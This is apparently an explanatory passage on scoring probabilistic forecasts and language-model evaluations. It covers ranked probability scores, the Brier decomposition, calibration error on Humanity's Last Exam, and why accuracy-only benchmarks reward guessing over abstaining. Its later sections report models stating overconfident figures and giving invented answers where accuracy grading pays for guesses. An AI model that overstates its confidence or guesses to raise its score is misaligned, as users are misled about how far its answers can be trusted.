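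On 12 November 2026, the competition added two variables. One is the number of tropical storm days, which has three ordered ranges and uses the same kind of skill score. The other is the phase of the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a pattern of tropical cloud and rain that travels eastward around the globe. ECMWF scores the phase with the Brier score because it treats the phases as categories with no natural order.

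*The AI Weather Quest* (Talib, Loegel and colleagues, 2026) reports the first six months of results. Five models beat the climate forecast at both lead times between September and November 2025, and seven did between December and February. MicroDuet, which uses machine learning to correct ECMWF's physics-based forecasts, led in both periods. It was significantly better than those forecasts for all three variables at both lead times. The best purely data-driven model and the best hybrid showed few significant improvements except for precipitation.

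ECMWF's *Awards Webinars* lists CMAandFDU, SBUHybrid and IgnisNeuralis42 as the three top scorers for March to May 2026. MicroDuet's team was not among them. ECMWF had counted more than 45 competing teams by the end of the first year. Data-driven models have also improved. ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026), an announcement of 4 December, reports that the centre's first AI model for this range matches the probabilistic skill of its physics-based ensemble from the second week to the sixth.

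### Ratings from AI judges

Ratings are ordered too, and AI developers now collect them in large numbers by using one language model to judge another's responses. The judge might rate a response from 1 to 9, and developers usually keep only its most likely rating, which applies the same argmax step to the evaluator instead of the model under test.

Suppose a judge rates two responses and gives each a 50% probability of a 7. For the first response, it gives 40% to 8 and 10% to 6. For the second, it gives 10% to 8 and 40% to 6. The most likely rating is 7 for both, but the mean ratings are 7.3 and 6.7, so the judge prefers the first.

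Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested how much information this loses. They used four judges (GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B) on two collections of response pairs in which people had chosen the better response. A judge got one point for agreeing with the people and half a point for a tie. Replacing the most likely rating with the mean improved agreement in 92 of 120 comparisons. When the judges rated each response separately and without writing reasoning, agreement on the RewardBench collection rose from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama.

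Almost all of this gain came from breaking ties. The most likely ratings were tied in 17% of the pairs for GPT-4o, and within those pairs the mean picked the better response 72% of the time. Since a tie earns half credit, breaking them added 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or 3.7 of the 4.0 points gained. For Llama, the ties account for about 6.7 of the 7.1 points. On a finer scale of 1 to 99, the most likely ratings still tied in 20% of pairs for GPT-4o and 24% for Llama.

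Asking the judge to reason first concentrated its ratings, which left less information for the mean to capture. With separate ratings on RewardBench, dropping the reasoning step raised agreement by an average of 6.5 points when the researchers used the mean, but by only 1.4 points when they used the most likely rating. The 6.5-point gain came almost entirely from the three smaller judges. GPT-4o gained only 0.6 points, so the advice to skip reasoning may not apply to current judges, which are much stronger. Smaller judges also did worse without reasoning when they had to choose directly between two responses. Even after reasoning, GPT-4o did better with the mean than with the most likely rating (87.4% against 85.1%).

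More recently, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *JudgeMoE* that scores based on the whole distribution usually beat scores based on a single decoded rating. They also combined the distributions of several judges, choosing the weights separately for each example. In 12 of 16 tests, the combination agreed better with the reference ratings than the strongest single judge did.

A mean rating uses the order of the levels, but it assumes they are equally spaced and hides disagreement. A response with a 50% chance of a 1 and a 50% chance of a 9 has the same mean as one certain to get a 5. If low ratings signal danger, as they can in safety tests that rate severity, an evaluator should keep the whole distribution.

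### Whether near misses deserve credit

Researchers who forecast football matches disagree about whether a score should reward probability placed close to the outcome. Constantinou and Fenton argue that it should. A home win, a draw and an away win form a scale, they reason, because a team leading by one goal is one opposing goal from a draw and two from defeat. They wrote five test cases, each with two forecasts and a result, and decided which forecast ought to score better. None of the scores they found in nine earlier studies agreed with them on all five cases, but the RPS did. These are the last two cases, both of which ended in a home win:

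| Forecast | Home win | Draw | Away win | Brier score | Log loss | RPS (divided by 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 4, first | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.260 | 0.511 | 0.085 |
| Case 4, second | 60% | 10% | 30% | 0.260 | 0.511 | 0.125 |
| Case 5, first | 50% | 45% | 5% | 0.455 | 0.693 | 0.126 |
| Case 5, second | 55% | 10% | 35% | 0.335 | 0.598 | 0.163 |

In case 5, the forecast that gave the actual result a lower probability gets the better RPS, because the score covers two questions. That forecast was slightly worse on whether the home team would win (0.250 against 0.2025) but much better on whether it would avoid defeat (0.0025 against 0.1225). Constantinou and Fenton defend this ranking with the example of a gambler who bets that the home team won't lose.

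Wheatcroft (2019), in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*, rejects the method of test cases because a single result can't show which forecast was better. In case 1, the home team wins, and Constantinou and Fenton prefer a forecast of 100% to one of 90%. But if the true chance was 90%, the second forecast was perfect, and the first only looked better because the home team happened to win. Wheatcroft also objects to the gambler example, arguing that anyone who wants to bet on the home team avoiding defeat should evaluate forecasts of that event separately. Using a version of case 5 with less extreme probabilities, he shows that the RPS would give a better score to the forecast with less probability on a home win even if a home win were certain, because it would reward probability on a draw that could not happen.

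He then ran two simulations in which one forecaster always knew the true probabilities and another did not, and counted how often each score rated the first forecaster higher. The first simulation reused the five cases. The second drew realistic probabilities from bookmakers' odds on 39,343 English matches. The logarithmic score generally did best in both. The Brier score did better than the RPS when the two forecasters were very similar, and about equally well when they differed more. Wheatcroft recommends the logarithmic score, which ignores how a forecaster divides probability among the results that didn't happen.

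Wheatcroft's objection to the test cases is right, but his simulations are less decisive than they look. When one of two forecasters is known to be exactly right, and each is equally likely to be that one, the best way to pick between them is to choose the forecaster who gave the results the higher probability, and therefore has the lower total log loss. The logarithmic score was therefore almost certain to perform best. Real forecasting models are all wrong to some degree, and Wheatcroft largely leaves to future work the question of how a score should rank their errors.

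The choice between the ranked probability score (RPS) and a score that ignores order, such as the logarithmic score, probably depends on how much users lose from different errors. Someone who bets on a home win loses the same stake whether the match ends in a draw or a defeat, so the order of the results doesn't matter to them. A farmer who prepares for a dry month loses more in a very wet one than in an average one. If users act at different points on the scale, the RPS measures their losses better than a score that ignores order. If the aim is to find which model is closest to the truth from a small number of results, Wheatcroft's case for the logarithmic score is strong.

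### Use in language-model benchmarks

Language-model benchmarks seem to use the RPS rarely. This is reasonable for most of them, because the options in an ordinary exam question have no order and an RPS would depend on which answer was labelled A. But evaluators also tend to use other scores when outcomes are ordered. The RPS is the conventional score for ordered sports results, yet two language-model benchmarks built on the 2026 football World Cup emphasise other measures. *WorldCup Arena* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) summarises six models' match forecasts by their average accuracy of 63.9%, which was no better than backing the bookmaker's favourite. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) uses the Brier score as its primary measure, alongside top-answer accuracy. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026), which covers forecasting questions more generally, grades multiple-choice forecasts by accuracy, Brier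 score, log loss and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

One exception is *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (Koneru, Joe and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether models stick to scientific evidence when a user disputes it. The researchers took 770 claims from US climate assessments, in which experts had rated their confidence in each claim as low, medium, high or very high. They asked 19 models to choose the right rating and calculated the RPS from the probabilities the models gave each option. They chose the RPS because the Brier score and log loss treat all mistakes as equally wrong.

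Accuracy was still their main measure, but always answering "high" would have scored 53.9% on this test, because that share of the claims had that rating. Mistral-7B scored slightly less, 52.9%, when it saw only the claim and the user applied no pressure. When the user said that leading scientists disagreed with the correct rating, its accuracy fell to 4.3%. The RPS also showed that under the most damaging kinds of pressure, models tended to move far from the experts' rating rather than to a neighbouring one. This is partly because the user always argued for the end of the scale furthest from the correct answer.

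## Measuring calibration and sharpness separately

The Brier score, log loss and ranked probability score each reduce a set of forecasts to one number. Two models can get the same number for different reasons. One may assign probabilities that are too high to its answers, while the other may assign similar probabilities to its right and wrong answers. An evaluator can correct the first problem using a record of past answers, but that record can't supply the information the second model lacks. It is therefore useful to measure calibration separately from everything else that affects the score.

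### Murphy's decomposition

In 1973 Murphy, the meteorologist who later wrote about Finley's tornado forecasts, showed how to split the Brier score into three parts. Put all the questions with the same stated probability into one group. For group k, let pₖ be the stated probability, nₖ the number of questions and oₖ the share on which the event happened. Let o be the share over all N questions. Then

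Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

calibration error = sum over groups of (nₖ / N) × (pₖ − oₖ)²

resolution = sum over groups of (nₖ / N) × (oₖ − o)²

uncertainty = o × (1 − o)

Calibration error measures how far the stated probabilities are from the observed frequencies. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate cases that turn out differently, so higher resolution lowers the Brier score. The uncertainty term depends only on how often the event happens. According to the glossary of the software company Ultralytics, a model that always predicts the overall frequency is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution, so its Brier score equals the uncertainty term.

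The formula follows in two steps. Within a group, the average squared error is (pₖ − oₖ)² + oₖ(1 − oₖ), by the same algebra that showed that the Brier score is strictly proper. The average of oₖ(1 − oₖ) over all the groups equals o(1 − o) minus the resolution.

For models A, B and C, the event is that the top answer is right, which happened 80% of the time for each model.

| Model | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
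|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (80% on every question) | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| B (99% on every question) | 0.0361 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.1961 |
| C (100% on half, 60% on half) | 0 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.12 |

B's confidence is 19 points too high, and 0.19² is 0.0361. C's two groups were right 100% and 60% of the time, each 20 points from the average, and 0.2² is 0.04.

A model D could sort questions into the same two groups as C but swap their confidence levels, giving 60% on the questions it always gets right and 100% on those it gets right 60% of the time. Its resolution would still be 0.04, but its calibration error would be 0.16 and its Brier score 0.28, worse than giving 50% every time. Someone with a record of D's answers could swap the two confidence levels back and get C's forecasts.

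Hoessly (2025) warns in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* that clinical researchers often misinterpret the score, sometimes badly. It is easy to mistake it for a measure of calibration, but Model A's score of 0.16 includes no calibration error.

The three parts also depend on the choice of event. If the event is that the correct answer is "yes", every model tested on the same questions has the same uncertainty term. If the event is that the model's top answer is right, the term is a(1 − a), where a is the model's accuracy. This is 0.16 for a model with 80% accuracy and 0.0475 for one with 95%, so the more accurate model starts with an advantage unrelated to its confidence.

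### Sharpness and resolution

Sharpness, unlike resolution, depends only on the forecasts. One way to measure it on yes/no questions is to average p(1 − p), which is lower for sharper forecasts. The average is 0.16 for A, 0.0099 for B and 0.12 for C.

For A and C, these figures equal the Brier scores, as they do for any calibrated model, because its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. Among calibrated models on the same questions, the sharpest therefore has the best Brier score. This is one way to understand Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery's principle that forecasters should maximise sharpness subject to calibration. B is much sharper than C but has no resolution, and its Brier score is about twenty times the 0.0099 it would have had if its stated probabilities had matched the observed frequencies.

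### Reliability diagrams, ECE and RMS error

A real model may state dozens of different probabilities, with only a few answers at each. Evaluators therefore group similar probabilities into bins. A *reliability diagram* displays the result, and takes four steps to draw:

1. Sort the answers into bins by confidence, for example 50–60%, 60–70% and so on.
2. For each bin, calculate the average confidence and the share of answers that were right.
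3. Plot a point for each bin, with average confidence on the horizontal axis and the share right on the vertical axis.
4. Compare the points with the diagonal, where the two are equal.

Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence and points above it underconfidence. A has one point on the diagonal, B has one point 19 percentage points below it, and C has two points on it. The diagram is easier to interpret alongside a count of the answers in each bin, which shows how sharp the forecasts are and which points depend on very little data.

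The *expected calibration error* (ECE) summarises the diagram as the average vertical distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, write it as

ECE = sum over bins of (answers in the bin / N) × |share right − average confidence|

The *RMS calibration error* squares each distance before averaging and takes the square root at the end, so it gives large gaps more weight. Here are both for an imaginary model with 100 answers:

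| Confidence in the bin | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 15 points |
| 75% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 5 points |
| 55% | 20 | 7 | 35% | 20 points |

ECE = 0.5 × 15 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 20 = 13 points

RMS error = √(0.5 × 15² + 0.3 × 5² + 0.2 × 20²) = 14.1 points

The RMS error is never smaller than the ECE computed with the same bins. When all the answers in each bin have the same confidence, the square of the RMS error is the calibration error in Murphy's decomposition. Neither measure shows whether the model was overconfident or underconfident.

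### What can go wrong with calibration errors

Both figures depend on the bins. Consider a model that gives 81% confidence on 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 89% on another 50, of which 40 are right. It is right less often when it is more confident. A bin from 80% to 90% would contain all 100 answers, with an average confidence of 85% and 85 right, so the ECE would be zero. With bins five points wide, the ECE would be 9 points.

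Narrow bins have the opposite problem, because they hold few answers and chance can move the share of right answers away from its true value. If a perfectly calibrated model gives every answer 80% confidence, its accuracy will differ from 80% by about 10 points on average in a bin of ten answers, and by about 3 points in a bin of a hundred. With one answer per bin, model A would have an ECE of 32 points. A reader can't compare calibration errors from two reports without knowing how many bins and answers each one used.

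A more basic weakness is that a model can have an ECE of zero even if its confidence doesn't help distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. If a model gives the same confidence q to every answer and has accuracy a, its ECE is |a − q|, which is zero when q equals a, as it does for A. C also has an ECE of zero, although its confidence is far more useful.

For the same reason, ECE is not strictly proper. C could replace its 100% and 60% with 80% throughout, and its ECE would still be zero in the long run. On a test of limited size, less informative forecasts can even have a lower expected ECE. If a model has a 90% chance of being right on each of 50 questions and a 70% chance on each of another 50, reporting those figures gives an expected ECE of about 4.2 points, due to chance alone. Reporting 80% on all 100 lowers this to about 3.1 points, because a better-than-expected result on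 one half can offset a worse-than-expected result on the other. A developer who selected or trained models by ECE alone would therefore reward less informative forecasts.

Good calibration also doesn't show that a model answers for sound reasons. Shukla and Modi (2026) studied language models before and after *unlearning*, which trains a model to forget selected data. Models fine-tuned for the task had an ECE of about 0.04, and it stayed similarly low after unlearning, but the models then relied more on words that merely correlated with the answer.

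### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) publishes a calibration error for most of the models on its leaderboard. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and many outside contributors (2026) describe in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* how the evaluators ask each model for an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%, use another model, o3-mini, to check the answer against the key, and calculate the RMS calibration error.

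The earlier example of two models with almost the same accuracy but calibration errors of 20 and 51 points came from the November 2026 Scale Labs leaderboard. The model with the error of 51 is Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, according to Scale Labs figures from May. The other is probably newer, because Gemini had the highest accuracy in May's figures. Scale bases a model's formal rank only on how many models are significantly more accurate, so the two have the same rank despite the 31-point difference in calibration error.

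If a model's RMS error is above 50 points, its stated confidence has a worse Brier score than the 0.25 it would get by stating 50% for every answer. The Brier score can't be lower than the square of the RMS error, whatever bins the evaluator chose, because the average of a set of squared numbers is never less than the square of their average. Gemini's RMS error of 0.51 means its Brier score was at least 0.26, so by this measure its confidence figures were worse than no information at all. The same is true of 40 of the 53 models with a published calibration error.

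The error of 20 is harder to interpret. A model that always stated 66% or 67% would get about the same figure, but so could a model that was much more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. A user who wanted to know which answers to check would also need the resolution.

HLE probably makes models look more overconfident than they are on ordinary questions, because its creators rejected questions that leading models could answer. A model that answers 100 questions at 80% confidence and gets 80 right is perfectly calibrated, but on a test made up of the 20 it got wrong, it would have 80% confidence and very low accuracy. The effect is largest for the models used to filter the questions and for any that tend to make the same mistakes. On more ordinary tests, Michael and colleagues found that average confidence was only nine points above accuracy.

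Mistakes in the answer key also raise the calibration error, because confident right answers get marked wrong. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse suggested that around 30% of HLE's text-only chemistry and biology answers could be wrong, and HLE's team partly replicated the finding. Biology, medicine and chemistry make up about 18% of the test, so at that rate roughly 5% of all questions would have a wrong answer in the key. That is too few to explain a calibration error of 51 points, or the difference between 51 and 20.

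Newer results don't always include calibration. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was fourth on the November leaderboard, with an accuracy of 46.12% and no calibration error listed. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists the original HLE as a legacy test and uses HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions released in September 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 has scored 80.2% on it. In October, the front page of Scale Labs showed the three highest accuracies on HLE-Diamond without listing their calibration errors.

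### Whether better calibration is just higher accuracy

Models that do better on HLE tend to have lower calibration errors, but this could happen even if their stated confidence is no lower. If two models give 100% confidence for every answer, the more accurate one has the lower ECE. Yang and colleagues show that the same applies to the Brier score of a model's confidence. With constant confidence q and accuracy a, the score is q² + a(1 − 2q), which falls as accuracy rises whenever q is above 50%.

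A rough way to allow for this is to compare each model's calibration error with the error it would have had by claiming certainty on every answer, which is 100 minus its accuracy. These are the results for some of the HLE models:

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always certain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 | 97 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72 | 78 | 0.92 |
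| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50 | 75 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 | 64 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 56 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 | 54 | 0.95 |
| Second place, November 2026 | 46.5% | 20 | 54 | 0.37 |
| First place, November 2026 | 54.8% | 39 | 45 | 0.86 |

From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, calibration error fell by 21 points while accuracy rose by 25, so the extra right answers are enough to explain the improvement. By contrast, GPT-5's error is much further below the error of a model that is always certain than GPT-4o's is. The first-place model has a lower error than GPT-5, but its error is closer to that of an always-certain model.

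Yang and colleagues tested more formal ways of controlling for accuracy. They compared eight pairs of open-model configurations. Three pairs were a large and a small model from the same family, and five were the same model with more and less reasoning. The models answered questions from five tests, ranging from 198 questions (GPQA Diamond) to 2,841 (MMLU-Pro). The researchers measured confidence in three ways: a number the model stated, the probability it gave to its answer being true, and the share of ten runs that agreed with the first. This produced 120 comparisons. Before any control, the greater a model's accuracy advantage over the other in its pair, the lower its ECE tended to be relative to the other's (the two differences had a correlation of −0.67).

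They then applied three controls and counted how often each one reversed the ECE ranking. The overall shares below are calculated from their breakdown by method and type of test.

| Control | How it works | Rankings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Instance-aligned | Keeps only questions that both models got right or both got wrong | 38% |
| Distribution-aligned | Reweights the more accurate model's answers to match the other's accuracy | 43% |
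| Candidate-aligned | Asks both models to judge the same pool of answers | 36% |

At least one control reversed the ranking in 72% of the comparisons, but all three did so in only 10%. Reversals were much less common when the two accuracies were within ten points. Half of the MMLU-Pro rankings held under all three controls, compared with 21% to 25% on the other tests. The researchers counted reversals for both ECE and the Brier score, and resampled the questions to check whether chance could explain them. A typical reversal persisted in 92% of the resamples, so most were probably real, though about half persisted in fewer.

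A reversal doesn't necessarily mean the original ranking was wrong, however. Model A is perfectly calibrated, with 80% confidence and 80% accuracy. A weaker model states 65% confidence on every answer and is right 60% of the time, so its ECE is 5 points. Distribution alignment brings A's accuracy down to 60% by multiplying the weight of each right answer by 0.75 (0.6/0.8) and of each wrong answer by 2 (0.4/0.2). A's confidence stays at 80%, so its ECE rises to 20 points and it falls behind the weaker model, even though its stated confidence was reliable on the original data.

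The reweighting assumes that if the questions became harder, the model's spread of confidence on right answers and its spread on wrong ones would both stay the same. But a model that recognises hard questions would lower its confidence. The instance-aligned control can mislead for a similar reason, because it also selects answers by whether they were right. Yang and colleagues recommend distribution alignment as the default, but the candidate-aligned results seem stronger evidence that raw rankings can mislead, because both models judge the same answers, with no selection or reweighting by outcome. However, that control measures how well a model judges a proposed answer, which may differ from how well it judges its own.

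Whether to control for accuracy depends on the question. A user deciding whether to trust a model's "90%" on similar questions needs the ordinary calibration error, even if that error is low because the model is more accurate. A researcher claiming that larger models, or models that reason for longer, are better at estimating their own uncertainty needs to control for accuracy. Yang and colleagues present their framework as a diagnostic and leave to future work whether it predicts which models work better in practice.

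### Confidence in the wrong answers

High accuracy can also hide overconfidence when language models are compared with other kinds of classifiers. In *When High Accuracy Hides Poor Calibration*, Fonseca, Prenassi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small and large language models to classify texts and compared them with logistic regression, an older statistical method known for good calibration. The language models were more accurate but markedly overconfident. On ECE and the Brier score, they sometimes appeared better calibrated than logistic regression because their many right answers outweighed severe overconfidence on the wrong ones.

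An invented example shows how this can happen. A language model assigns 99% confidence to its answer on every text and is right 97% of the time, while logistic regression assigns 88% and is right 85% of the time. Their ECEs are 2 and 3 points, so the language model looks slightly better. But its error rate is three times what its confidence implies, while logistic regression's is only 1.25 times the implied rate. Someone who skips checking whenever the stated risk of error is 1% would care much more about the language model's miscalibration.

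Fonseca and colleagues propose the *Balanced Brier Score*, which balances the contributions of right and wrong answers within each confidence bin. By this score, both small and large language models were substantially worse calibrated than the usual measures had indicated, and this matched their reliability diagrams.

Giving right and wrong answers equal weight would reward a calibrated model for misreporting its confidence, because even a well-calibrated model must sometimes be confident and wrong. Suppose a model states 97% confidence in every answer and is right 97% of the time. Its average squared error under equal weighting would be (0.03² + 0.97²) / 2, or 0.47, and it could lower this to 0.25 by stating 50% on everything.

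Log loss can expose the problem without creating that incentive. In the example, miscalibration adds 0.013 nats to the language model's expected log loss and 0.004 to logistic regression's, so the language model is worse calibrated by this measure. A balanced score may still help check how confident a model is when it is wrong, but it shouldn't be the only measure of calibration.

A perfectly calibrated medical model can still have a much higher Brier score for patients who have a condition than for those who don't. If 10% of patients have a disease and a model gives everyone a 10% risk, its predictions match the actual rate, but it scores 0.81 on the patients with the disease and 0.01 on the others. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) reports much higher Brier scores for patients with a condition and interprets this as a sign that the classifiers' errors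 in confidence are concentrated among them, but the difference alone doesn't establish that. The researchers also tried giving these patients more weight in training, which lowered the Brier score for them but raised it for the other patients and overall.

### Calibration after post-training

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then use *post-training* to make it follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. The best-known evidence that post-training can damage calibration comes from OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. On part of MMLU, the original model's probabilities for the answer options closely matched how often those options were correct, and the match was clearly worse after post-training.

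One explanation, from the tianpan.co blog post *Your Accuracy Went Up and Your Calibration Collapsed* (2026), is that the models developers use to score answers in post-training favour confident answers whether or not they are right. The post also argues that choosing prompts by accuracy has a similar effect, because the prompts that score best tend to remove hedging.

Two of the studies described earlier suggest that the effect of further training on calibration depends on the source of the confidence and what the training rewards. In Terranova and colleagues' tests, instruction tuning worsened the calibration of token likelihoods but improved that of stated confidence. Turtel and colleagues more than halved GPT-OSS-120B's calibration error by using the logarithmic score as the training reward, so further training can improve calibration when it penalises false confidence.

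The HLE results show that this remains a problem for newer models, at least when they state their confidence on very hard questions. Yang and colleagues found that the open models they tested, mostly from 2024 and 2025, often assigned high confidence to their answers on questions that both models in a pair got wrong. The problem was worse when the models stated their confidence than when it was measured by agreement between repeated answers. None of these results repeats the GPT-4 comparison, which requires option probabilities from the same model before and after post-training. For most closed models, only the developer can make that comparison.

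## Why accuracy rankings favour guessing over abstaining

A model can *abstain* from a question instead of answering it, for example by replying "I don't know". Accuracy gives an abstention the same score as a wrong answer, zero, although someone who relies on the answers will often prefer the abstention because it prompts them to look elsewhere.

### The value of a guess

A model with probability p of answering a question correctly has an expected accuracy of p if it answers and 0 if it abstains, so answering is better whenever p is above zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that abstaining is never the best choice on any test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for an abstention or an error. OpenAI's summary of the paper for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), gives the example of a model asked for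 a stranger's birthday. Guessing "September 10" has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" has none. On a four-option question, a blind guess has a 25% chance.

Suppose model C from the earlier example had abstained on the five questions where its confidence was 60%. Its user would have received five right answers and no errors, but the model's accuracy would have fallen from 80% to 50%. An accuracy ranking would then put it below the overconfident model B, which would still score 80%.

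An evaluator can remove this incentive by deducting L points for each wrong answer. The expected score for answering becomes

p − L × (1 − p)

which is above zero, the score for abstaining, only when

p > L / (1 + L)

| Penalty for a wrong answer (L) | Answer only if confidence exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 (accuracy) | 0% |
| 1/3 | 25% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

The threshold L / (1 + L) is the decision threshold c from the earlier cost model, applied to the choice between answering and abstaining. Model C scores 8 − 2L if it answers all ten questions and 5 if it abstains on the five it is uncertain about. Abstaining scores higher when L exceeds 1.5. At L = 1.5, the threshold is 60%, which equals C's confidence on those five questions.

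Exam boards have long used such penalties, including in India's JEE, NEET and GATE exams and earlier versions of the American SAT, as Kalai and colleagues note. According to *Check The Scoreboard* (2026), a study of exam-style scoring for language models, the traditional penalty for a wrong answer is 1/(n − 1) points on a question with n options. With four options, this is the 1/3 in the table. A blind guess then scores zero on average, but a student who is 30% sure of an answer still gains on average by giving it.

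Partial credit for abstaining has the same effect. In one prompt from *I-CALM* (2026), a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1 and "I don't know" earns 0.4. If p is the probability of being right, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when p − (1 − p) is above 0.4, so the threshold is 70%.

### Two models on SimpleQA

OpenAI illustrates the problem with two of its own models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

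| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Abstained | 1% | 52% |
| Points per 100 questions, L = 0 | 24 | 22 |
| Points per 100 questions, L = 1 | −51 | −4 |
| Points per 100 questions, L = 3 | −201 | −56 |

Out of every 100 questions, the older model, o4-mini, answered 51 more than the newer model, getting two more right and 49 more wrong. It therefore leads by two points on accuracy, but trails by 47 if one point is deducted for each wrong answer, and by 145 if three are deducted.

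The ranking reverses once the penalty L for each error exceeds about 0.04, which is very small. At that point the scores are equal (24 − 75L = 22 − 26L). o4-mini is therefore the better choice only for someone who would accept about 25 extra errors to get one extra right answer.

Both models score below zero at L = 1, so a model that abstained on every question would score higher. When gpt-5-thinking-mini answered, it was right 46% of the time, just under the 50% needed to break even. It abstained much more than its predecessor, but still not enough for a user who gives errors and correct answers equal weight. These scores apply the penalty after the fact, and the models might have behaved differently if they had known about it.

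### How common accuracy-only grading is

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks, taken mainly from the mid-2025 versions of two popular leaderboards. Nine graded each response as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining: GPQA, MMLU-Pro, IFEval, Omni-MATH, BBH, MATH, MuSR, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam.

The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to rate responses to real user requests from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a 3 or 4 means the response doesn't meaningfully help the user, and a 5 or 6 means it is fair but has problems such as factual errors. A plain "I don't know" could therefore get a lower rating than a partly invented answer. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds that four older benchmarks, MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K, also give no credit for abstaining.

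The arithmetic shows that guessing raises accuracy, but it doesn't show how much accuracy-based tests have made real models guess. Kalai and colleagues trace many false answers to the first stage of training, when a model learns to imitate text containing facts too rare to learn reliably. They argue that accuracy-based grading helps explain why later training hasn't removed these errors, because developers want their models to do well on the main leaderboards. OpenAI accepts that evaluations don't directly cause false answers. Its release of gpt-5-thinking-mini also shows that a developer will sometimes accept slightly lower accuracy for fewer errors.

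The connection is more direct when developers use a benchmark's questions and grading for training. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* gives the example of GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. If the training reward depends on matching the correct number, abstaining is never rewarded.

*Check The Scoreboard* seems at first to show that penalties make little difference. It tested 31 models on three multiple-choice benchmarks and found that the traditional exam penalty ranked them in much the same order as accuracy. But if a model never abstains, its average score with that penalty is

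(n × accuracy − 1) / (n − 1)

which rises and falls with accuracy. Even a much larger penalty would leave the ranking unchanged if no model abstained. The models did rarely abstain on the two easier benchmarks, though they did so more on the hardest, and GPT-5 models rarely abstained at all. The result therefore shows mainly that a penalty can't change a ranking much until models differ in how often they decline to answer.

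### Telling the model the penalty

Kalai and colleagues propose that evaluators add a penalty to the main benchmarks and state it in each question's instructions. The model would read that it should answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, because an error costs t/(1 − t) points and "I don't know" scores zero. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.)

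They give two reasons for stating the threshold in the instructions. First, if the penalty is hidden, developers have to guess how cautious a model should be, and no single level of caution is best for every penalty. A model that is told the threshold can adapt and do well at all of them. Second, the evaluator doesn't have to find the one correct penalty, which would depend on the question, the product and the user, because even an arbitrary threshold is fair if the model knows it.

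*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) describes the wording in the team's later *Nature* article (2026). This version, an *open rubric*, gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and the threshold, t, for an abstention. The score equals t + (1 − t) × (the penalised score), so both scores rank models in the same order at any given threshold. Four leading models abstained more often as the threshold rose, but at 75% and 90% all four scored worse than a model that always abstained.

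Moon then tested whether smaller open models follow the rule at all, using twelve versions of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. These are the average abstention rates on 500 short factual questions:

| Prompt | No threshold | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule as proposed | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the added line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The added line told the model to reply with only its answer or with "I abstain". It raised abstention by about 70 percentage points at every threshold, but raising the threshold from 50% to 90% never increased average abstention. Reporting only the 91% figure would make these models look very cautious about errors, when they were mostly reacting to the format.

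Moon also checked whether models answered individual questions at a high threshold after declining them at a lower one, which a model that follows the rule should never do unless its confidence has changed. One model did this on 40% of the questions. Two somewhat larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, responded to the threshold when Moon told them the probability that an answer was correct, but when they had to judge their own answers, they hardly changed how often they abstained.

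A stated penalty therefore tests two abilities at once: judging how likely an answer is to be correct and acting on that judgement. An evaluator can separate them by asking for an answer and a confidence level, then applying the threshold afterwards. Moon tried this by asking each model whether its own answer was true and calibrating the probability of "true" using questions with known answers. The models answered 46% of the questions at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. At 50%, they scored clearly better than with the "I abstain" line.

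However, the method needs suitable data. When Moon calibrated the probabilities on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, and applied them to PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, the models did worse at the 75% threshold than if they had always abstained.

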